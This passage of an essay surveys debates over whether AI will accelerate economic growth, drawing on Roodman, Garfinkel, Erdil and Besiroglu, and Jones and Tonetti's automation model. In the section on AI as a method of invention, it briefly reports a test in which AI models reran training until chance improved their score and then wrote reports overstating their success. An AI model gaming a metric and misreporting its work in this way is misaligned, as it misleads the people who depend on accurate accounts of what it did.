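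Roodman also tested how well the model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of simulations based only on data up to 1700, so the model implied about a 5% chance of growth that fast. Output in 1870 and in 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of simulations based on all the earlier data. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles, because growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

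AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend when doubling times are plotted against world output on logarithmic scales. But AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude, and scales that cover thousands of years can make large departures look small. On Roodman's own chart, for example, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on a straight line. The formal test is better evidence, and it counts against a single smooth process.

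Roodman's theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1, and output starts at 1. If people invest enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much of the other three inputs and technology makes each twice as productive. If they then invest the same share of this larger output, each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. Growth speeds up because people reinvest output in every input, including technology. Growth stays steady in Solow's model because labour and technology are assumed to grow at fixed rates.

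Growth can still explode even if ideas get harder to find. In one illustrative version, this can happen as long as φ is above −9, and Roodman's reworking of the US data gives about −3. The threshold is much lower than in Kremer's model because capital and skills grow along with population, and because Roodman gives fixed natural resources a share of only a tenth.

### Garfinkel's critique of the data

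All these studies depend on estimates of ancient populations. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that the estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly before industrialisation. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

The datasets also overlap, so agreement between these studies is weak confirmation. Kremer took most of the early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." DeLong built on Kremer's data, and Hanson on DeLong's. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500.

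Early output figures add little information beyond population estimates. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each.

Garfinkel finds that the evidence fits a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long acceleration. Before industrialisation, economies depended on plants and animals for most of their energy, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. Changes in several of these conditions within a few centuries could have moved the economy from one kind of growth to another. The finding that English productivity didn't grow before 1600 fits this account fairly well, although it covers only one country.

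Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to the population data up to 1700 and estimated B with a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This interval excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth. In a reply, Roodman pointed out that the growth rate doesn't have to be proportional to population for growth to explode, because any B above zero is enough. Most of Garfinkel's interval is above zero, so the data before 1700 don't rule out acceleration either.

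The researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but argued that a constant growth rate before industrialisation would have absurd consequences. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would mean growth by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000.

If the economy had grown at the same rate before AD 1 as between AD 1 and 1500, and income per person didn't change, a population of 170 million in AD 1 would mean that only about 13,000 people were alive in 10,000 BC. That is implausibly few, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But this result is very sensitive to the figure for AD 1. As Christiano acknowledged, if the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives growth by a factor of about 100 in the earlier period, and a much more plausible starting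 population of 1.7 million.

Christiano also objected that a model with three separate eras has more parameters to adjust and is a poor fit to the data since 1500, which are better than the earlier data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce irregular growth after 1500. New World crops such as potatoes and maize also boosted population in that period, which makes any underlying trend harder to see.

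Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about causes. Christiano argued that needing many changes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless there is some reason they all happened together. Garfinkel replied that the changes could have triggered one another, and that historians generally believe the changes happened at roughly the same time.

Archaeologists have also tried to estimate early populations by methods such as counting radiocarbon-dated remains. In several regions these counts show bursts of growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. That would fit separate growth eras better than smooth acceleration. But a society that changes how it lives also leaves behind different kinds of remains, so the counts may rise even if the population doesn't. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the counts are nearly useless for choosing between the two accounts.

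Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair for the period before 1500. Nobody in this debate doubts that growth is far faster now than it was 10,000 years ago. An account that divides history into separate eras doesn't rule out another acceleration, as Hanson's projection of a further era shows.

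### Why world growth stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Women worldwide had an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. Growth in total output is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person, so slower population growth alone took about one percentage point off world economic growth. Catch-up growth in countries such as China made up for some of this. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. That is very fast by historical standards, but it shows no sign of the continued acceleration that Roodman's equation predicts.

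Kremer had expected population growth to slow eventually. The simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, but population can grow only so fast. As technological progress speeds up, population falls behind and income per person starts to rise. At first, higher incomes help more children survive. As incomes rise further, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and education becomes more valuable. After that point, extra output makes people richer but no longer adds more people to come up with ideas, which ends the feedback that had driven acceleration.

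If φ is 1, technology's growth rate keeps rising as long as population grows. If φ is below 1, earlier population growth may speed up technological growth for a while, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, as in Jones's model.

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that models in which ideas get harder to find can explain both acceleration over thousands of years and steady growth since the nineteenth century. These models allow growth to accelerate only when more output leads to more people, so without that link it isn't surprising that growth hasn't risen since 1880.

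Roodman is less convinced that population explains the steady growth. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Jones would answer that rising education and a growing share of people in research made up for the slower population growth.

In Roodman's more detailed model, technology can lead people to have fewer children and invest more in education. Growth in the model still explodes because output continues to feed into skills, capital and research. The important disagreement is therefore about whether anything else can replace a growing population as a source of ideas. Education and capital have not replaced it well enough to make world growth accelerate since the 1960s, though some people expect that AI could.

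The end of acceleration is less puzzling in Hanson's account, since growth should be steady within an era. But growth levelled off well below the rate in Hanson's preferred version. Garfinkel's single jump fits the slowdown more easily, because it gives no reason to expect further acceleration once the transition to an industrial economy is over. But it is little help in predicting future growth, since it doesn't explain what would cause another jump or how likely one is. Roodman's model makes a definite prediction, and the case against it will be much stronger if growth remains near its recent rate through the 2030s.

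## Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

Economic growth in the most advanced economies did not clearly rise when electricity and computers spread, but it did rise over the generations in which Britain industrialised. Forecasters who agree on this history can still disagree about the effects of AI because they have to decide which part of it applies.

### How the comparison drives the forecast

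The argument for expecting no lasting rise in growth has three premises:

1. AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and computers.
2. Electricity and computers did not lastingly raise growth in the frontier economy.
3. Whatever prevented them from doing so will also apply to AI.

The argument for a lasting rise has the same structure but compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians can study how electricity or industrialisation affected growth, but they can't tell from old data whether AI resembles either one.

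Neither earlier general-purpose technologies nor the Industrial Revolution offers much evidence about how AI will affect growth. Only a few general-purpose technologies have spread through the American economy since 1870, and growth might have fallen without them. The Industrial Revolution is a single case, or one of two if the Neolithic Revolution, when farming began, counts as a similar event. It was also a period of change rather than a single technology. Steam, its best-known technology, added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth at its peak. Someone who compared AI with steam alone might therefore expect about as small an effect on growth as someone who compared it with electricity.

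Some made-up probabilities show how much depends on the choice. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of lastingly raising frontier growth if it resembles the Industrial Revolution, and a 5% chance if it resembles electricity. If p is the probability that the Industrial Revolution is the better comparison, the overall chance is

0.60p + 0.05(1 − p).

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the 5% doubled to 10%.

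| Probability that the Industrial Revolution is the better comparison | Chance of a lasting rise | Chance if the 5% becomes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 15% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 55% |

Raising p from 10% to 90% makes a lasting rise about five times as likely. Doubling the chance of a lasting rise in the electricity case never adds more than five percentage points to the overall chance. Better trend-break tests and growth accounts would mostly improve the estimates within each case, while p depends on what AI can do and how people use it.

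AI could match the Industrial Revolution's acceleration without causing explosive growth. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimates, British productivity growth became two and a half times as fast after 1810. If growth in US income per person rose by the same factor, from 2% to 5% a year, income would double every 14 years instead of every 35. At 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, output doubles in under three years. No frontier economy has grown that fast, so a forecast of explosive growth needs support beyond the historical comparison.

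### The case for continuity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. They say people should think of it as a tool they can control, not as a new kind of being, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they aren't calling AI unimportant.

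Some researchers argue that a new technology has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People then learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest. Similarly, electric motors brought American factories their largest gains only after owners had put up new buildings.

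A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives more recent examples. Hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, until nearly a year after the first ones came out, when OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching to one automatically. Institutions can be even slower. Air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious.

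Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a breakthrough in AI shouldn't weaken anyone's confidence in their view, nor should a disappointing new model strengthen it. This is consistent, because they expect the delays to come from outside the technology, but it means that news about what AI can do hardly tests their view. A better test is how quickly firms and public bodies reorganise around AI.

*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) draws a similar lesson from electricity and the digital computer. General-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but the changes are gradual and staggered. Staggering greatly reduces the effect on national growth rates. If AI raised output by 50% in every sector within the same ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, compared with about 0.8 points if sectors made the change at different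 times over fifty years.

Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden jump in growth but much weaker evidence against a lasting increase, because a technology can spread slowly and still leave growth permanently faster. Steam took more than a century to spread through Britain, and growth there was faster afterwards than before, though steam may not have been the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out a similar lasting increase from AI. They decline to predict what will follow the world they describe, and compare the attempt to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

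Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, even calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". People who call AI a normal technology and those who expect a second Industrial Revolution therefore disagree less than the labels suggest. They mainly disagree about how fast change will come and whether AI could get around the limits that people and organisations impose.

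Narayanan has become slightly less firm about those limits. The 2025 guide argued that AI could not overcome them even by doing the research needed to improve its own design. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

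The limits on how fast AI spreads may also be easier to change than a timescale of decades suggests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that if AI speeds up the search for new drugs while clinical trials still take years, people should look for ways to make testing faster, such as simulating parts of it. If regulators and companies make many such reforms, AI could spread faster than electricity did.

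Garfinkel's lesson about gradual change has an exception. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, Garfinkel expects an unusually profound change, most similar to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. On this view, AI could resemble electricity for some time and those revolutions later, depending on how much human work it replaces.

### Why replacing labour could be different

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that most technologies, including electricity and computers, don't accelerate growth. They would not expect explosive growth from cheap fusion power, and would consider it unlikely from AI if AI were just another technology.

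Some argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could replace labour. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, power stations and computers, but it can't produce more workers in the same way. If capital's share of income is 0.3, as in Solow's model, doubling the machines with the same number of workers raises output by only 2^0.3, or about 23%. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs, an economy could double both its machines and its effective workforce, and output would double.

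The effect is larger once the economy also invests in research. Suppose that a 1% increase in all the inputs that output can buy raises output directly by β%. More research spending also raises productivity. In Jones's equation, a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology by λ/(1−φ)%. Growth keeps accelerating if

β + λ/(1−φ) > 1,

because each round of reinvestment then produces a larger percentage increase than the one before.

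Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/(1−φ) from Bloom and colleagues, which already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If output can buy only capital, β is about 0.3, and adding the two values gives 0.62. If output can also buy labour, β is about 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth accelerates in this model when the sum exceeds 1, so replacing labour is enough to turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

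They also estimate how fast an economy could grow without technical progress, just by adding AI workers. At 2023 hardware prices and a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost about $15,000. Growth would then exceed 30% a year if the economy invested about 20% of its output. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, the cost rises to about $150,000 and the same growth would require investing all output, which makes explosive growth unlikely at those prices. The calculation leaves out robots and assumes that equipment wears out slowly. However, hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

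Even a level effect could be dramatic. Under one assumption about how much the remaining human tasks would limit output, Erdil and Besiroglu find that cheaply automating 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. That would mean growth of about 36% a year if the gain took 15 years, or about 6% a year if it took 80. Whether the gain counts as explosive could therefore depend on the speed of adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

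Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and consider each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. One objection is that governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got both out anyway. This shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from reaching other countries, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules on how hospitals or courts may use one.

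If AI can do nearly every task in the economy, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%. Someone who thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving this century would therefore put the chance of explosive growth by this route at about 25%.

The argument that AI will cause explosive growth rests mostly on growth models. To raise the probability of such growth from 5% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI will cause it as if it won't. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that almost all the standard models allow explosive growth once AI can cheaply replace workers. But those models share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence because nobody has observed an economy that could buy labour as easily as machines.

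### Land in 1800 and labour now

Industrialisation is a partial precedent for AI because coal made Britain less dependent on land, which people could not easily produce. Today, each additional machine adds less to output than the last if there are no additional people to work with it, much as each additional worker once added less on a fixed amount of land.

The parallel with land also gives some idea of how far labour's importance to production would have to fall for growth to keep accelerating. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the increase in output from 1% more land fell from 0.54% to 0.29% during industrialisation. The corresponding figure for labour today is about 0.7%. If it fell by the same proportion, to about 0.38%, doubling everything except human labour would raise output by 54% instead of 23%. Growth would be considerably easier to sustain, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's model,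 labour's figure would have to fall below 0.32% for growth to keep accelerating, even if AI could do all the research and no other input ran short.

Coal replaced land effectively because it took over a few very large uses, mainly heat and power. Labour has far more uses. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that machines would have to cut hair, poach eggs and comfort crying toddlers to take over the whole economy. Even office work is difficult to replace completely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six AI models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

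The distribution of income hasn't yet changed as much as it did during industrialisation either. By Crafts's figures, landowners' share of British income fell by more than half in that period, while labour's share of American income has fallen only a little in the 2020s. Labour's share could stay high for a long time even if AI eventually replaced most work, because the tasks that only people can do may become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. A stable share is therefore poor evidence about the future, but it suggests that the economy still depends heavily on human labour.

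When machines replaced muscle power, workers could also move into other kinds of work. Kishtainy describes how new technologies created jobs for engineers, telephone operators and software designers, especially from the late nineteenth century onwards. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison, because people then could move from physical to mental work. It isn't obvious what they would move to if machines took over mental work too. New kinds of job might still appear, but they would not make human labour scarce again if AI could do them too.

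Removing one limit on growth may expose another. British growth accelerated after land became less important, but it did not explode, partly because the economy still needed workers and could not produce them at will. AI might similarly run into a shortage of energy, land or equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu count slowing population growth as one such obstacle, which interrupted an acceleration that had raised growth rates about thirtyfold since early farming. A simple rule for rare events then gives a 40% chance that another obstacle appears before growth increases tenfold. They think the true figure is lower, because built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land and the sun supplies vastly more energy than people use. Those figures leave a lot of room for growth, but they don't show how quickly people could build the power stations and factories needed for it.

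### AI as a method of invention

AI might also affect growth by changing how people invent things, as Crafts suggested and Kishtainy thinks likely. That alone wouldn't set it apart from earlier technologies. Computers also helped researchers, yet growth per researcher kept falling. In Jones's equation, a better research tool raises growth only for a time. For a lasting effect, AI would have to do more, such as act as additional researchers whose numbers grow with the economy, or make each discovery more useful for making the next.

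The best evidence that AI can make important discoveries comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that is stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

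These proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know, but they don't show that it can replace a mathematician. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Whether people can understand the proof matters for later inventions. Mathematicians can already use the result, and many earlier theorems depended on it. But TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. In Mokyr's account of the Industrial Revolution, inventors kept making progress because they understood why their techniques worked. If mathematicians can't extract the ideas from a proof, it will help them less with the next problem,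 although other AI systems may be able to build on the code.

Results in AI research itself have been less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, without internet access. Neither model had seen the paper on the human method.

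Fable 5 found no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Its method also seemed to be copied from existing techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then wrote reports that overstated their success. Two newer models that apparently knew the paper from their training data still failed to match its result. These models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

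*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more open-ended test. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. The agents used less than half of their budgets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The result also suits the general view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the study. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

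Kapoor and colleagues attribute the contrast to a growing gap in AI's performance between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. This explanation fits the mathematical proofs and the rejected papers, but it fits the Epoch test less well because that test had a numerical score. A proof checker can determine whether each step is valid, whereas a training experiment is expensive and its result depends partly on luck. Most research outside mathematics is more like the training experiment, so progress on famous conjectures may be a poor guide to how soon AI will speed up work on batteries or drugs.

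These tests cover only three papers, and their results may not last. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on the length of tasks, largely in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. If later models can match new human methods in several fields without having seen them, the number of effective researchers could grow with computing power instead of population. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for accelerating growth depends on this.

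## Growth forecasts for AI based on past automation

Economists can forecast AI's effect on growth by treating AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, and measuring how earlier stages affected growth. This approach doesn't require them to decide whether AI resembles electricity or the Industrial Revolution. In the most detailed attempt, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that American productivity would barely have grown since 1950 if machines had not kept taking over new tasks. They also find that AI could take decades to raise growth by much, because people would still have to do some tasks.

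### Why some tasks hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. A weak link is essential and hard to improve, so it limits total output however fast other tasks improve. In its simplest form, their production function is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential.

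With two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

If the economy completes 2 units of each of two tasks, output is 1. Suppose a machine then makes the first task cheaper. Doubling that task to 4 units raises output to 1.33, and increasing it tenfold raises output to 1.82. Even if the first task becomes free and unlimited, output rises only to 2, because production still needs the second task.

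Automating some of a job's tasks may not eliminate the job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. But Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and the other parts still need a person.

For a whole economy, the gain depends on how much of national income goes to the tasks that become free. If that share is s and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

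(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones uses the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and assume it earns a third of national income. The table applies the formula to both cases.

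| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

A gain of 19% spread over twenty years would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, less than computers added in the late 1990s. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, also gives 19% for replacing all cognitive labour. But the post puts cognitive labour at half of the economy's inputs, and the formula gives 19% for that larger share if the elasticity is 0.2.

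These figures are probably too low even if the elasticity is right, because they assume that nothing else changes. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If they doubled the workforce in the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. The figures also leave out new investment and any inventions that the AI produces.

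The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. If people could easily substitute computing for other things, they would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. In the private business sector, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. Jones and Tonetti choose an elasticity of 0.3, the average from a review of studies measuring how easily capital can replace labour. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In the model, all these figures are upper limits, because capital also replaces labour by taking over new tasks.

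### What automation added to past growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm saves money later, as the machine's cost keeps falling. If a clerk and a machine can each process a payroll for $100, and the machine's cost falls by 4% a year, the firm will pay about $66 ten years after switching.

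On this account, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' yearly improvement − people's yearly improvement).

Baseline growth covers people's own improvement at their tasks and any productivity gains unrelated to automation. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate it at no more than −0.1% a year, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital's share averaged 0.35, which gives

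−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year,

the actual rate of TFP growth. It may seem odd that people hardly improved, but the official figures had already taken out the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate without a computer would be at writing essays today than in 1950, and suspect that the answer is not much.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks after 1950. Machines did about a third of the tasks in private business that year and 81% in 2023. Without further automation, the tasks machines already did would have kept getting cheaper and earned a shrinking share of income, as computers have since 2000. Capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, so improvements in machines would have mattered less each decade. TFP growth would have been 87% lower. Stopping automation in 1987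 instead would have removed about half of later TFP growth in retail and software and 20% in the computer industry.

If this is right, automation may have kept American growth near 2% a year. The calculation probably exaggerates the loss, though, because it assumes researchers would have continued improving the same machines at the same rate. If they had been unable to automate new tasks, they could have worked on something else.

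The estimate also depends on an AI tool. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. In the January 2026 draft, they called this the key weak link in their results.

In their checks, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation reduces the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. By the same method, stopping automation would then have barely reduced TFP growth. Changing the elasticity matters less, but the loss still ranges from 57% of TFP growth with an elasticity of 0.1 to 134% with 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. It is plausible on other grounds that automation was important, but the 87% estimate is imprecise.

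### Two simulations of the future

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes toward finding more ideas. They set φ to −2 in Jones's equation for research, so ideas become much harder to find.

One simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. In the March 2026 draft, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. A half-point rise in growth would be very hard to detect. Kejriwal and Lopez's 95% confidence interval for the long-run American growth rate, based on 137 years of data, was about four times as wide as that rise.

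The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. As in Roodman's model, infinite income is a sign that the equations leave out physical limits. The dates aren't forecasts, because the simulation starts around 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

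Jones and Tonetti also simulate three ways automation could end. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If the last 3% of tasks always needs people, growth finally falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the third case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower simulation, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so several decades of data wouldn't show which one the economy was on.

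These numbers have changed with each draft. The January version put the income gain in 2060 at 19%, and Jones's slides from May put it at 15%. The slides also raised growth in 2040 in the faster simulation from just under 10% to 13%. The acceleration started slowly in all the drafts from January to May. Jones and Tonetti issued another version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026, so the spring figures are not from the latest version.

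### How close the model is to explosive growth

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly automation and invention reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth.

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model when AI can replace labour. With past patterns of automation,

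Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.98,

and with an automation rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.1.

The first value is so close to 1 that small changes in the assumptions determine whether growth becomes explosive. With the rest of the formula unchanged, an elasticity of 0.2 gives a Φ of about 0.9, while an elasticity of 0.5 gives 1.3, which means explosive growth. Even when Φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate is very sensitive to its value. If population grows by 1% a year, that rate is Φ/(1−Φ) per cent. Jones and Tonetti's more exact value of 0.95 gives 19% a year, reached only after a very long transition, while 0.90 would give 9%. The model is therefore much more useful for estimating the speed of change over the next few decades than for predicting long-run growth.

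Some of the acceleration also comes from an assumption unrelated to AI. To match the historical data, the model includes a drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, which could reflect workers and capital being used less productively than they could be. Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades. If it disappeared and nothing else changed, growth would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, slightly more than the whole increase they predict by 2075. The historical data don't yet show the feedback loop speeding up. By ChatGPT's estimates, the automation rate in private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000.

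### Whether automation could go much faster

Critics mostly accept the account of the past but doubt that it is a good guide to AI. The blogger at Bayesian Investor objects that the model has a fixed list of tasks, including many that machines are slow to take over. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view the elasticity hardly matters, because growth would be limited by other constraints, such as energy, rather than by human labour.

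Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for keeping the list of tasks in their model fixed. When every task is essential, adding new ones can reduce output, because each is another possible weak link. They also argue that most new tasks are new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The model can treat such changes as higher productivity in an existing task. They tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, but it was far more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

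Using a fixed list of tasks doesn't clearly make the forecast too slow. ChatGPT considered only tasks people already did in 1950, which leaves out work such as designing software or repairing computers. If people do most of the tasks that have appeared since, machines do less of today's work than the estimated 81%, and full automation is further away.

The speed of automation matters much more. People still did an estimated 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%, or 70 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%. Reaching 1% by 2035 would require a rate of about 25% a year, roughly 14 times the historical rate.

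Jones and Tonetti expect slower automation because it has been slow so far, even for technologies that looked nearly ready. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they succeeded in a US government race in 2005. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night among the tasks likely to need people for decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and cites the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That trend comes largely from software tasks, so it is good evidence that cognitive work will become easier to automate but much weaker evidence about physical work such as wiring a house.

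*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises different objections. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks in the same fixed proportions, but companies have strong reasons to concentrate on bottlenecks, where improvements are worth most. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI faster than anything else. Finally, its values for λ and φ, which describe how research effort and past discoveries affect new ones, are based on the past. AI could change both by helping scientists search earlier work and choose better experiments.

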